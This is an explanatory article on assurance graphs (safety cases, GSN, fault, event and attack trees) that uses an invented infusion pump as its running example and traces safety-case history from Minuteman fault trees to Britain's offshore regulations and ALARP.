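# Assurance graphs: safety cases, security arguments and the management of risk

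## What an assurance graph is

An assurance graph is a diagram of nodes and links used to assess or justify the risk of a system. Some show how the system could fail or how somebody could attack it. Others set out the argument, made by the people responsible for the system, that its remaining risk is acceptable. Engineers draw them for equipment whose failure can kill, such as aircraft, reactors, railway signals and medical devices, and security specialists draw them for computer systems that intruders may target.

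### An invented infusion pump

*Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), guidance for makers from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes an infusion pump as a device that pumps fluids into a patient in a controlled manner. Hospitals use these pumps every day. The problems the FDA found most often in reports were software error messages, mistakes in use, broken components, battery failure, alarm failure, and delivery of too much or too little fluid. Some makers could not find the cause of a problem, but later analysis traced many of these cases to the pump's design.

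The pump in the examples below does not exist, and all its numbers are illustrative. It stands at the bedside on a general ward and connects to the ward's network. Five features matter:

- Rate software runs the motor at the rate that the nurse has entered.
- A hardware limiter, independent of the software, measures the flow with its own sensor and cuts the power to the motor when the flow passes a ceiling. A technician sets the ceiling by hand.
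- A flow clamp pinches the tubing shut when the power fails or somebody opens the pump's door. Without it, gravity could empty the bag into the patient.
- A drug library holds the highest permitted dose of each drug, and the pump rejects any entry above that limit.
- Software updates, including new versions of the drug library, arrive over the network.

Nurses program the pump, hospital pharmacists maintain the drug library, and technicians service the hardware. The FDA defines an infusion pump system as the pump, tubing, network, patient, user and surroundings. This wide boundary makes sense because an overdose can begin outside the pump. A nurse may type 50 instead of the prescribed 5.0, or an intruder may send the pump a forged drug library.

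The hospital's chief medical officer has to decide whether to put the pump into service. She did not design it and cannot repeat the maker's tests, but she will be held responsible for the decision if somebody dies.

### Assurance, risk and the lifecycle

Assurance is justified confidence that a system has a required property, such as safety or security. In *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), assurance means the grounds for that confidence, and people can trust a system without adequate grounds. Winstead's 2023 slides distinguish between having enough evidence to conclude that a claim holds, enough to conclude that it fails, and too little for either conclusion. For example, a chief medical officer who reads "no overdoses observed" needs to know whether the maker ran a million test infusions or twelve.

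A claim is a true-or-false statement that an argument is meant to support. NIST's stricter definition requires a claim to limit the value of a clearly defined property, limit the uncertainty about that value, and hold for a stated period under stated conditions. "The pump is safe" meets none of these requirements, while "On general wards, with software version 3.2, equipment failures cause a harmful overdose in fewer than one infusion in a million" meets most of them but doesn't state how sure the maker is. Evidence is the material that directly supports the lowest-level claims, such as a test result, an analysis or a service record.

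A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. The pump's main hazard is overdose, in which it delivers more drug than the patient should have, and the harm is the resulting injury. A threat is a possible source of deliberate harm, such as an intruder on the ward network or a resentful employee with a technician's password. One hazard can have both accidental and deliberate causes. NIST gives the example of a car whose driver may lose control because the steering fails or because an attacker has taken over. It uses the word "adversity" to cover hazards, threats and attacks.

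John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, treats risk as the severity of a harm multiplied by its frequency. He adds in *Assurance and Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2017) that severity is hard to quantify in general, though people can usually rank the harms that a given system might do. Regulators then set a tolerable frequency for each rank. US civil aviation guidance, meant as an aid to engineering judgement, suggests about one in a billion flight hours for a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing, and about one in ten million for the next rank down. For the invented pump, the tolerable frequency of a harmful overdose is one in a million infusions.

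Safeguards lower a risk but rarely remove it. The risk left after the chosen safeguards is called residual risk, and somebody must accept or refuse it. On the ward, that person is the chief medical officer. She has to decide without certainty because, as NIST points out, people can observe that a system is insecure, but no observation lets them declare an arbitrary system secure.

Her decision falls at one point in the system's lifecycle. The stages overlap and their names vary, but a common sequence is concept, design, build, approval, operation, change and retirement. The maker decides to build a networked pump, adds the limiter to the design, manufactures the device and seeks approval. Nurses then use it for years, while the maker changes the software and the pharmacists change the library, until the hospital scraps it. A claim that was true at approval can later become false. NIST warns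 that reusing a system in a new setting may violate the assumptions on which people judged it trustworthy. For instance, a limiter ceiling that protects adults could be far too high for newborn babies.

### Graphs of failure and graphs of argument

Engineers use three main diagrams to work out what can go wrong. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event, here an overdose, and works back to the combinations of failures that would cause it, which the analyst joins with AND and OR gates. An event tree runs forward in time from one event, such as a power cut, and branches at each safeguard according to whether it works. An attack tree has the form of a fault tree, with an attacker's goal at the top and the steps towards it below.

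The British Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines an assurance case as a reasoned and compelling argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system will operate as intended for a defined application in a defined environment. A safety case is an assurance case about safety, and a security case is one about protection against deliberate attack. Authors can write either in prose. The case becomes an assurance graph when they draw its claims and evidence as linked nodes, usually in Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) notation or Goal Structuring Notation (GSN).

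The links mean different things in the two families. In a fault tree, a link from "limiter fails" to "overdose" means that the failure helps to cause the overdose, whereas in an assurance case, a link between "the limiter works" and "the pump is acceptably safe" means that the first statement is a reason to believe the second. *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, part of the UK Ministry of Defence's online safety guidance (ASEMS Online), treats argument graphs as a way to explain how the available evidence bears on a top-level claim.

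The families are connected when a graph of failure is used as evidence in a graph of argument. SCSC's sample evidence node is labelled "Fault Tree for Hazard H1". A whole analysis, perhaps of hundreds of events, appears in the argument as one item. In the following fragment of the pump's safety case, each statement is supported by those indented beneath it.

- C1. The pump is acceptably safe for drug infusions on the hospital's general wards.
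  - C2. Equipment failures cause a harmful overdose in fewer than one infusion in a million.
    - C3. They stay below that frequency if the limiter meets its specification.
      - E1. Fault tree for overdose.
    - C4. The limiter meets its specification: it stops the motor in at least 999 of every 1,000 cases of excess flow.
      - E2. Bench tests of the limiter.
      - E3. Service records showing that the pumps on the wards carry the limiter that the maker tested.
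  - C5. An intruder on the ward network cannot cause a harmful overdose.
    - C6. Every attack path that the maker's security team found has to get past the limiter.
      - E4. Attack tree for overdose.
    - C4, as above.

The fault tree supports C3 but could not support C2 by itself, because its result depends on how often the limiter fails. The maker has to defend that figure separately, with tests (E2) and records that tie the tests to the pumps in use (E3). The attack tree needs C4 for the same reason.

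A full case would be much larger. FDA's *Safety Assurance Case* (2014) lists nine sources of hazard for infusion pumps: operational, environmental, electrical, hardware, software, mechanical, biological, chemical and use. The fragment covers parts of three or four and leaves out the nurse's typing error. Chapman (2015), in *The Role of Evidence in the Review of Infusion Pumps*, quotes the FDA's advice that the extent of the argument should match the pump's potential risk, its complexity and how familiar its risks are.

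### Nodes, shared nodes and cycles

Each labelled item in the fragment is a node. Directed links join the nodes, and here each link runs from a claim (the parent) to something that supports it (the child). In a tree, every node except the top one has exactly one parent. The fragment is nearly a tree, but C4 has two parents, C2 and C5, which makes it a shared node. As a result, the fragment has ten links between its ten nodes, one more than a tree of that size would have.

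Steps in an argument often share nodes. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, notes that a structured argument need not be a tree, since one subclaim or item of evidence can support several steps, and SCSC allows an element to have many parents. Even so, some published collections hold only trees. Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026), in *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, gathered 39 drone safety arguments, each about a single requirement. They averaged 28.25 nodes and 27.27 links, almost exactly one link fewer than nodes, as in a tree. These arguments are small compared with real assurance cases, which Rushby says are huge, with dozens of items of evidence for testing alone.

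Sharing saves work, but support that is strong enough for one parent may be too weak for another. A limiter that fails once in 1,000 cases of excess flow is a good safeguard against rare software faults, but an intruder who controls the software can cause excess flow repeatedly. If the limiter's failures are independent, a thousand attempts give roughly a 63 per cent chance of at least one overdose. C5 would therefore not follow from C4, even if C4 were true.

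An argument may not contain a cycle, which is a path of links that leads from a node back to itself. SCSC therefore requires a GSN diagram to be a directed acyclic graph, a graph of directed links without cycles, and forbids any claim to support itself, directly or through other claims. Suppose the maker argues that every software update is genuine because the pump checks its digital signature, and that the signature checker is genuine because it arrived in a software update. The two statements support each other, but nothing else supports either. An intruder who replaced the checker would make both false, yet they would still be consistent with each other. The maker needs evidence from outside this circle, such as a checker that the factory wrote into memory that no update can alter.

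Some circular arguments are harder to spot, because authors often read one claim assuming that its neighbours are true. Rushby shows that if every subclaim in a step may assume all the others, the reasoning can become circular without a visible loop in the diagram. He avoids this by letting each subclaim assume only those before it.

The reasoning in an assurance graph must not contain cycles, but the system it describes may contain many. NIST describes complex systems as those in which causes and effects can form feedback loops. On the ward, a false alarm may lead a nurse to silence the pump, which may then hide a real fault. A tree of causes represents such a loop poorly, which limits the evidence the tree can supply to an argument.

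### What the chief medical officer can see

Without a graph, the chief medical officer would receive test reports, a hazard analysis, software specifications, a security assessment and training manuals. Each of these may be accurate even if nobody has written down how they combine to show that the pump is safe. According to the University of York's *COM04 The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)*, safety cases relied almost exclusively on narrative text before York developed its notation, though York had a reason to stress the contrast because it was describing the impact of its own research.

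An assurance graph should show a decision-maker something she could not see in a pile of reports. One example is how design elements connect to safety measures, which is the reason FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* gives for using safety assurance cases. The FDA recommends but does not require these cases for new, changed or modified infusion pumps. When it announced its guidance in the Federal Register (2014), the FDA called them one method of improving pump safety.

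Such a connection can expose a mismatch between documents. Rushby sketches an argument in which a claim of correctness needs test results, a description of how the testers chose the tests, and version records confirming that they tested the software now in use. For the pump, the test report might cover version 3.1 while the wards run 3.2. Both facts could be in the pile, two hundred pages apart. In a graph, the claim that the two versions match needs its own node, and if the maker has no evidence for the claim, that node has nothing beneath it.

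A graph also makes clear which part of an argument an objection affects. For example, the chief medical officer might question the step from C6 to C5 by asking whether the security team missed a path, such as an intruder forging a drug library that permits a dose too high for a frail patient but too low to trigger the limiter. If the team did miss that path, C6 would still be true, since it covers only the paths the team found, but C5 would no longer follow from it. C2, which concerns equipment failures, would be unaffected. SCSC similarly claims that GSN improves understanding among the people involved and so the quality of their debate.

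SCSC also states that its notation documents an argument but does not establish that the argument is true. The chief medical officer can spot an unsupported claim if it appears in the diagram, but the diagram will not show her a hazard that nobody thought of. A GSN author can put the assumption that all credible hazards have been identified in its own node so that readers can challenge it, but whether the assumption is true depends on the hazard analysis.

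## Fault trees and attack trees, from the 1960s

The fault tree and attack tree in the pump's safety case are calculations as well as drawings. To judge what they support, the chief medical officer needs to know how their numbers combine.

Engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories devised the fault tree to study whether a Minuteman nuclear missile could launch by accident. Ericson's *Fault Tree Analysis* (2000) credits H. Watson and A. Mearns with the idea and dates it to about 1961. Bell's report on the missile's launch control system followed on 15 September 1962. Much of the report's method survives in Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan*, which required contractors on a later version of the missile to estimate the probability of an unwanted launch and of an authorised launch whose armed warhead lands outside the permitted area. They also had to find the failures that contributed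 too much to either probability and recommend corrections. Boeing began using fault trees on commercial aircraft in about 1966, and the nuclear industry adopted them in the 1970s.

### Gates, cut sets and probabilities

Bell's engineers explained the method with a domestic hot-water tank. The unwanted event is a burst tank, which happens when the relief valve fails (A) and the gas keeps burning because the temperature sensor (B), the controller (C) or the gas valve (D) has failed. An AND gate represents an event that occurs only if all its inputs occur, and an OR gate represents an event that occurs if any of its inputs does. In Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false, multiplication stands for AND and addition for OR, so the tank bursts when A(B + C + D) is true.

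Multiplying out gives AB + AC + AD. Each of these products is a cut set, a set of events that together cause the event at the top of the tree. A cut set is minimal if removing any one event leaves a set that no longer causes the top event. The tank's tree has three minimal cut sets, each with two events, so no single failure can burst the tank. A minimal cut set with only one event would be a warning, because that event alone would burst it.

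To calculate a probability, the analyst needs to know whether the events are independent, meaning that the occurrence of one does not influence the other. For two independent events:

- P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)
- P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

The last term removes the cases that the sum counts twice. When both probabilities are small, this term is tiny, and Bell's engineers dropped it in all their calculations. With many cut sets, the full formula adds the probabilities of the individual sets, subtracts the probability of each pair occurring together, adds that of each triple, and so on.

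The probabilities at the bottom of the tree usually come from failure rates. If a part fails at a constant rate λ, the chance that it has failed by time t is 1 − e^(−λt), or roughly λt when that product is small. Bell's example is a circuit with a failure rate of 250 per billion hours. Its probability of failing within 30,000 hours is about 0.0075. The constant rate leaves out early failures and wear. Bell's engineers warned of a tendency to trust such numbers while "forgetting their shaky foundations", but they still thought the figures useful for finding the critical parts of a system.

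### The pump's overdose tree

The pump's tree has an overdose at the top. The illustrative figures below are probabilities per infusion, except those for the limiter and the clamp, which are probabilities for each time the pump needs them.

- Overdose (OR)
  - The motor runs too fast and nothing stops it (AND)
    - Rate software fails: 1 in 1,000
    - Limiter fails: 1 in 1,000
  - The bag empties into the patient by gravity (AND)
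    - Free flow starts: 1 in 100,000
    - Clamp fails: 1 in 100

The motor branch gives 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or 1 in a million. The gravity branch gives 1/100,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 10 million. Together they come to 1.1 in a million, which is already slightly above the safety case's limit of 1 in a million, unless some of these overdoses do no harm.

Now suppose that the rate software and the limiter share a power supply. In 5 of every million infusions, a voltage fault in that supply makes the motor race and also disables the limiter's sensor. Since the power has not failed, the clamp stays open. This fault belongs under both sides of the motor branch. With S for the software failure, L for the limiter failure and V for the voltage fault, the branch becomes (S + V)(L + V), which multiplies out to SL + SV + VL + VV. VV is the same as V, and SV and VL are redundant because V is enough by itself.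 The branch reduces to SL + V, so the voltage fault alone is a minimal cut set.

| Minimal cut set | Overdoses per million infusions | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage fault | 5.0 | 82% |
| Software fails and limiter fails | 1.0 | 16% |
| Free flow starts and clamp fails | 0.1 | 2% |
| Total | 6.1 | 100% |

The maker can use the table to decide where to spend money. A limiter ten times as reliable would lower the total only from 6.1 to 5.2 in a million, while a separate power supply for the limiter would bring it back to 1.1.

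An analyst who skipped the algebra would miss this. Adding the voltage fault to each side gives each a probability of 1,005 in a million, and multiplying the two gives about 1.01 in a million, so the branch hardly seems to change. Boeing's plan includes a proof that working gate by gate always gives too low a probability when branches with a common event meet at an AND gate. At an OR gate, the result is either correct or too high. The plan's exact remedy is to simplify the Boolean expression before putting in any numbers.

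For events that are not independent, the rule is P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). When the pump's motor runs too fast, the limiter now fails in about 6 of every 1,000 cases instead of 1. A bench test that runs the limiter from a healthy supply would still show a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. The test report in the safety case could therefore be accurate while the claim it supports is false on the ward.

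The limiter's figure also depends on how often technicians test it, because a failed limiter goes unnoticed until the motor races. Bell's engineers worked out the effect of testing for two parts that must both fail. Compared with checking neither part, checking one of them halfway through the period, and replacing it if it had failed, cut the probability of a double failure by 25 per cent. Nine evenly spaced checks cut it by 45 per cent. Even instant detection cut it by only half, because the other part could still fail unnoticed. The engineers were surprised that it made no difference whether they checked the more reliable part or the less reliable one.

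### Event trees and the reactor study

Nuclear engineers had a harder problem because reactors had many more safeguards and there were no accidents to count. According to Wellock's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, an adviser to the US Atomic Energy Commission met Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in March 1972. The commission had recruited him to estimate the probability and consequences of a major reactor accident, and he proposed using fault trees. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the work in 1975 and published it that October. NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) took 60 people three years and cost about four million dollars. Reactors of the type it covered had run for some 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel, so the team had to estimate the risk without data on past meltdowns.

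Rasmussen's team used event trees to organise the possible accidents. The NRC's *Accident Definition and Use of Event Trees* (1975), an appendix to the study, describes them as a modified form of the decision trees used in business. One of its examples starts with a broken cooling pipe. The analyst asks in turn whether the reactor shuts down, whether emergency cooling reaches the core, whether the plant removes radioactivity from the air inside the containment building, and whether it removes the heat. These four yes-or-no questions give at most 16 sequences, each with its own probability and consequences. Fault trees help estimate the chance that each safeguard fails. Rasmussen's team treated every failure as possible and gave it a probability, whereas earlier safety analyses had specified redundant safeguards without examining what would happen if they failed completely.

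An event tree also records outcomes that a fault tree leaves out. An event tree for the pump could start with the rate software failing, which happens in 1,000 of every million infusions. If we ignore the voltage fault, the limiter stops the motor in 999 of these cases and fails in one. The fault tree counts only that one, but stopping the motor could harm a patient whose blood pressure depends on the drug, so the other 999 infusions need analysis too.

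The voltage fault is an example of what the reactor study calls a common mode failure, in which a single event causes several failures. The NRC devoted a separate appendix to such failures. They matter for reactors because the safety of a plant with several backup systems depends on those systems not failing together.

The study's executive summary put an individual's chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in five billion a year, with 100 plants running. Critics attacked the calculations. According to *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), by the NRC's historian, a review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the methods but called some of the calculations "indefensible" and objected that the summary hid the uncertainty. The NRC disavowed the summary. Two months later, in 1979, the accident at Three Mile Island destroyed a reactor. Rasmussen's team had listed small coolant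 leaks and operator error as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown, and both played a part in the accident. One accident cannot vindicate the method, but this one fits the view of Bell's engineers that such figures are better for finding critical areas than for stating an exact risk.

### Attack trees

Security specialists kept the logic gates of fault trees but changed the calculations. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier made attack trees widely known with an article in a programmers' magazine, though the idea was already a few years old. His patent application, filed in December 1996, describes a tree whose nodes can carry costs, times or probabilities and can represent defences as well as attacks. *Attack Tree Origins*, published by Amenaza, which sells attack-tree software, also points to an earlier paper Schneier wrote with Chris Salter, O. Sami Saydjari and Jim Wallner. That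 paper drew on a working group sponsored by the US National Security Agency, which suggests that intelligence agencies had used the idea before it became public.

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) uses a safe as its first example. A thief can open it by picking the lock, learning the combination, cutting it open or arranging for a faulty installation. These are alternatives, so they sit under an OR node. Some routes need several steps, such as getting the owner to say the combination and eavesdropping when he does, and these steps sit under an AND node. The analyst puts a cost on each lowest step and uses these to work out the costs further up the tree. An AND node costs the sum of its children, because the thief has to pay for them all, while an OR node costs as much as its cheapest child, because the thief needs only one.

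Here is the same calculation for the pump. The attacker's goal is to take control of the rate software, and the prices are again illustrative.

- Take control of the rate software (OR)
  - Log in as a technician (AND)
    - Steal a technician's password: $2,000
    - Gain access to the ward network: $3,000
  - Tamper with an update at the maker: $20,000

Logging in costs $2,000 + $3,000 = $5,000 and the tampered update costs $20,000, so the cheapest attack costs $5,000. Suppose the hospital moves its pumps to a separate, guarded network, which raises the cost of access from $3,000 to $25,000. Logging in then costs $27,000, but the cheapest attack costs only $20,000, because the attacker would switch to the update. Making access $22,000 more expensive has therefore raised the cost of the cheapest attack by only $15,000. Once access costs $18,000, the two routes are equally expensive, and further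 spending on the network doesn't make the cheapest attack more expensive until the maker protects its updates better.

Schneier found the same effect with the safe. If the cheapest attack is to pay a $20,000 bribe to somebody who knows the combination, the owner can pay that person more, so that the bribe costs $80,000. But the cheapest attack then costs only $60,000, presumably the price of having thugs threaten that person. Users of the e-mail encryption program PGP worried about the length of their encryption keys, but Schneier's tree for PGP included much easier attacks that longer keys would not have stopped, such as recording what users typed.

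Repeated steps cause errors here too. Suppose an attacker needs the ward network both to log in and to silence the pump's alarm. If network access appears under both branches of an AND node, the sum includes its cost twice, although the attacker pays only once. The analyst then overestimates the cost of the attack, which is more dangerous than underestimating it. As with the voltage fault, the remedy is to find the repeated step before adding up the costs.

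### Adding the defender

A basic attack tree has no place for the hospital's response, so analysts extended it. Broccia, ter Beek and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the understandability and user acceptance of Attack-Defense Trees*, describe an attack-defence tree as a game between two players. Each node is an attack or a defence. It can have children of its own kind, which break it into steps or alternatives, and at most one child of the opposite kind, which counters it. In their example, a thief who wants the Mona Lisa enters the Louvre by the door, the museum secures the door with an alarm or cameras, and the thief defeats the alarm by obtaining both its username and password. In the pump's tree, the guarded network would become a defence under "gain access to the ward network", and the counterattack might be to bribe a network engineer. The reader can then see which defences the analyst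 has tried to defeat.

An attack tree works back from one goal, but an intruder in a hospital may move from a reception computer to a file server and on to the pumps, and several routes may pass through the same machine. An attack graph lets these routes share nodes, each of which represents a step or a position the attacker has gained. Drawing one by hand for a large network is slow, and *Automatic Generation of Security Argument Graphs* (Tippenhauer, Temple and colleagues, 2014) cites attack graphs as one of the few areas of security assessment in which automation had made progress. The paper's own graphs combine attacks with the system's workflows and devices to argue about its level of security.

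Some recent work on attack trees has focused on checking them. Broccia and colleagues report that researchers have studied whether a tree agrees with the system it describes and how repeated labels affect the results (the double-counting problem above). Analysts can also use model checking, in which software systematically explores the possible behaviour of a formal model, for example to work out where a limited defence budget would do most good. Several research tools and at least three commercial ones now support attack or attack-defence trees. Broccia and colleagues found no earlier experiments on how well people understand the diagrams, and ran two of their own.

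### Why failure frequencies do not carry over

Giving each attack step a frequency and reusing the fault-tree formulas would mislead the hospital. In the overdose tree, the software and the limiter fail together about once in a million infusions because, apart from voltage faults, the two failures coincide only by chance. An attacker who needs a password and network access doesn't depend on chance in this way, because he can steal the password, keep it, and work on the network until he gets in.

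The hospital's defences also change what the attacker does. A better limiter doesn't affect the clamp, so the maker can improve one branch of a fault tree without revising the figures for the others. But guarding the network makes tampered updates more likely, because they become the attacker's easiest route. Ten years without a tampered update would therefore be weak evidence of how likely one is in the first year after the network changed.

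Probabilities can still be useful if they describe one kind of attacker making one attempt. Schneier lets a node carry the probability that an attack succeeds or the likelihood that somebody tries it. For an attacker who picks the single route most likely to work, an OR node should take the highest of its children's probabilities, not their sum. The result applies only to that attacker. Organised criminals will pay for an expensive attack and risk prison, while bored graduate students will rarely bribe anybody. A resentful technician already has a password and network access, so the login route costs him almost nothing, with or without the guarded network. The $5,000 and $20,000 figures are prices for an outsider who knows his options and wants to save money.

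### What the trees leave out

A fault tree covers only the causes that its author connected to the top event. The pump's tree leaves out the nurse's typing error, so the true frequency of overdose is higher than 6.1 in a million. The missile trees had similar gaps. Boeing's definition of a fault excluded human intervention, and Bell's engineers had a symbol for failures whose probability they could not state but judged small enough to treat as zero. If one of these failures sat under an AND gate, they could ignore the whole branch. That was often reasonable, but a reader who sees only the final probability cannot tell how many such judgements went into it. For attack trees, Schneier recommends giving the tree to someone else to add nodes and repeating this, possibly for months. He admits that an attack may still have been forgotten, and no formula in either kind of tree can estimate how much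 a missing branch would change the result.

Attack trees also go out of date faster. Schneier expects their values to change as attacks become easier and analysts learn more. If somebody stole the maker's signing key, the price of tampering with an update could fall sharply in a day, and the hospital would be relying on a wrong figure until somebody recalculated the tree.

Neither kind of tree contains a reason for accepting the risk that remains. The chief medical officer could read that overdoses occur in 6.1 of every million infusions without learning why the maker kept the shared power supply, what a separate one would cost, or whether another pump would be safer. Rasmussen's team had far more data, and compared reactor accidents with fires, dam failures and air crashes. They judged the risk comparatively small, but the executive summary of the NRC study left the decision on whether it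 was acceptable to a broader part of society than the analysts.

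## Safety cases as a legal duty, from 1965

Under British law, a company that runs a dangerous plant has to argue in writing that it has made the risk low enough, and a regulator decides whether the argument is good enough for the plant to operate. Companies wrote these arguments, called safety cases, as ordinary reports for many years before anyone drew one as a graph.

### Reactor licences after Windscale

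In October 1957 a fire in the core of a reactor at Windscale, in north-west England, released radioactive material into the surroundings. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*, the fire led to Britain's first Nuclear Installations Act and to an inspectorate. The inspectorate at first covered only civil power stations, so the law did not yet apply to Windscale.

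*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of the safety case to the British nuclear industry in 1965. But the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965* consolidated earlier Acts, and Parliament had provided for site licences in 1959. Today the duty to write a safety case comes from the conditions attached to each licence. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for its inspectors, *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), cites a condition that the licensee must produce an adequate case for any operation that may affect safety.

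The practice also grew out of a dispute at Hartlepool, where the inspectorate stopped construction of the reactors in the early 1970s because an inspector was unhappy with the design of the boilers. The redesign took nearly 18 months and cost the national electricity company a great deal of money. To avoid such late objections, the company began to submit a preliminary safety report before building started. An early case therefore helps the operator too, because a design is cheaper to change before it is built.

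ONR doesn't prescribe the format of a case. It expects the licensee to identify the hazards systematically, explain why the risks are low enough, and link its claims to evidence through arguments. The case should also state the limits within which staff must run the plant.

### From prescribed equipment to an argued case

*Regulatory reform*, by the safety consultancy Risktec, traces the spread of safety cases beyond reactors to two chemical accidents, at Flixborough in England in 1974 and at Seveso in Italy in 1976, and to the European directive and British regulations that followed. The British rules of 1984 for large chemical sites gave particular weight to the safety of people living nearby.

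Safety cases became compulsory in the offshore oil industry only after another disaster. On 6 July 1988 explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea and killed 167 men. The government published the report of the public inquiry, led by the judge Lord Cullen, on 12 November 1990. Cullen's central recommendation was that the operator or owner of every offshore installation should prepare a safety case and submit it to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. In his later article *The public inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster*, he called for a complete rewriting of the offshore rules so that safety systems could suit each site.

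Under a prescriptive rule, the state chooses the safeguard and an inspector checks that the company has fitted it. A goal-setting rule instead sets the result the company must achieve, and the company has to choose its safeguards and show that they are enough. A rule that every infusion pump must have a hardware limiter would be easy to enforce, but the invented pump would pass even though its limiter shares a power supply with the rate software. If the maker had to show that overdoses are rare enough, it would need to look for causes such as the voltage fault, and a regulator could ask whether it had.

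Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra argue in *The future of goal-based assurance cases* that prescription, in the form of accepted standards, works well where technology is stable and experience is long, and that explicit arguments suit fast-moving technologies better. Britain's offshore regime uses both approaches. Further regulations set standards for particular hazards such as fire and explosion, and the safety case is meant to show how the company controls all of them together. Some managers feared that these supporting rules would bring prescription back.

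### Who writes, who accepts and what HSE can refuse

The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations took effect on 31 May 1993. The operator of a fixed platform, or the owner of a mobile rig, writes the case. It must show that the company has adequate systems for managing safety and has cut the risks from major accidents to the lowest level that is reasonably practicable. Management must consult the workers' safety representatives while preparing it. HSE assesses the case and decides whether to accept it. Since 30 November 1995 it has been an offence to operate an installation without an accepted case.

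HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) describes how assessors sent companies written "issue notes", graded by severity. A company had to resolve the matter in a Level 1 note before HSE could accept its case, while the matter in a Level 2 note might prevent acceptance. By the end of March 1995 HSE had issued 13 notes at Level 1 and 575 at Level 2, and companies had resolved 545 of the 588. In a limited sample of the notes, almost 45 per cent concerned engineering, 40 per cent hazard analysis and risk assessment, and 15 per cent management.

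Some notes led to physical changes. One floating platform got six new mooring lines, and a drilling rig got extra heat protection on the routes to its lifeboats. Another rig's owner had not shown that the risks were tolerable and would not commit to improvements. It withdrew its safety case and stopped offering the rig for work in Britain.

Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* reports that HSE accepted 225 cases for existing installations by the deadline and refused none, though it accepted many only after the company had committed to major improvements. These improvements and the withdrawn rig show that the power to refuse affected what companies did. They do not show how many weak cases HSE accepted, so it may still have been lenient.

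### How low is low enough

The test that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) comes from a coal-mining case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949). The Court of Appeal held that an owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner may leave out a safeguard only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. The greater the risk, the less weight the sacrifice carries.

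British regulators combine this test with a scheme known as the tolerability of risk, which developed during the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor in the 1980s. The scheme classes risks as unacceptable, tolerable or broadly acceptable. HSE's guideline for the top of the tolerable region is a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. Below about 1 in a million a year, the risk is broadly acceptable. A company whose risk falls between these limits still has to show that reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate.

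HSE tests for disproportion by dividing the cost of a safeguard by the monetary value of its benefit and comparing the result with a "disproportion factor". It has no formula for the factor, but its guidance gives rules of thumb that its nuclear directorate took from evidence to the Sizewell B inquiry. These are up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. UKOPA (2006), the association of British pipeline operators, told its members that the factor rarely exceeds about 30.

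The pump can illustrate the calculation. A separate power supply for the limiter would prevent 5 overdoses per million infusions. All the other figures here are illustrative too:

- The hospital's pumps will give 2 million infusions over their life, so the new supply prevents 10 overdoses.
- One overdose in 20 kills, so it prevents half a death.
- At £2 million for each death prevented, the benefit is £1 million.
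- Fitting the supply to every pump costs £1.5 million.

The new supply costs 1.5 times its benefit, so it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but under a factor of 2 the hospital has to fit it. If the supply cost £4 million, the hospital could decline it under a factor of 2 but not under a factor of 10.

The answer depends on the inputs. If only one overdose in 40 kills, the benefit falls to £500,000, a third of the supply's £1.5 million cost, so the supply is no longer required at a factor of 2. The company writing the case usually chooses these inputs and has an interest in the result, so a regulator needs to check the assumptions as well as the arithmetic.

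### Other industries

Since 1990 the safety case has spread to several other fields, but often without the offshore regulator's power to stop work. The table shows the current position in each field.

| Field | Who writes the case | Who judges it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear sites, Britain | Site licensee | ONR | Licence conditions |
| Large chemical sites, Britain | Site operator | Safety and environmental regulators | Regulations of 2015, which call it a safety report |
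| Offshore oil and gas, Britain | Operator or owner | HSE, with the environmental regulator | Regulations of 2015 |
| Railways, Britain | Train and track companies | Rail regulator | Safety certificates and authorisations replaced safety cases in 2006 |
| Defence equipment, Britain | Project teams and contractors | Ministry of Defence | Ministry policy and contracts |
| Cars | Manufacturers and suppliers | Reviewers independent of the design team, sometimes from the same company | ISO 26262, an international standard for electrical and electronic systems |
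| Infusion pumps, United States | Manufacturer | FDA | Recommendation in guidance |
| High-rise housing, England | Whoever is legally accountable for the building | Building Safety Regulator | Building Safety Act 2022, for occupied blocks of at least 18 metres or seven storeys |

Cullen heard criticism of railway safety cases when he led the inquiry into the 1999 train collision at Ladbroke Grove in London. Haddon-Cave (2017) summarises the evidence in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. A senior railway inspector told the inquiry that using outside consultants to write the cases was "completely ineffective". Another witness complained that auditors followed paper trails instead of checking what happened in practice, and seldom asked whether the case itself was adequate. Operators tended to write their cases to satisfy the regulations.

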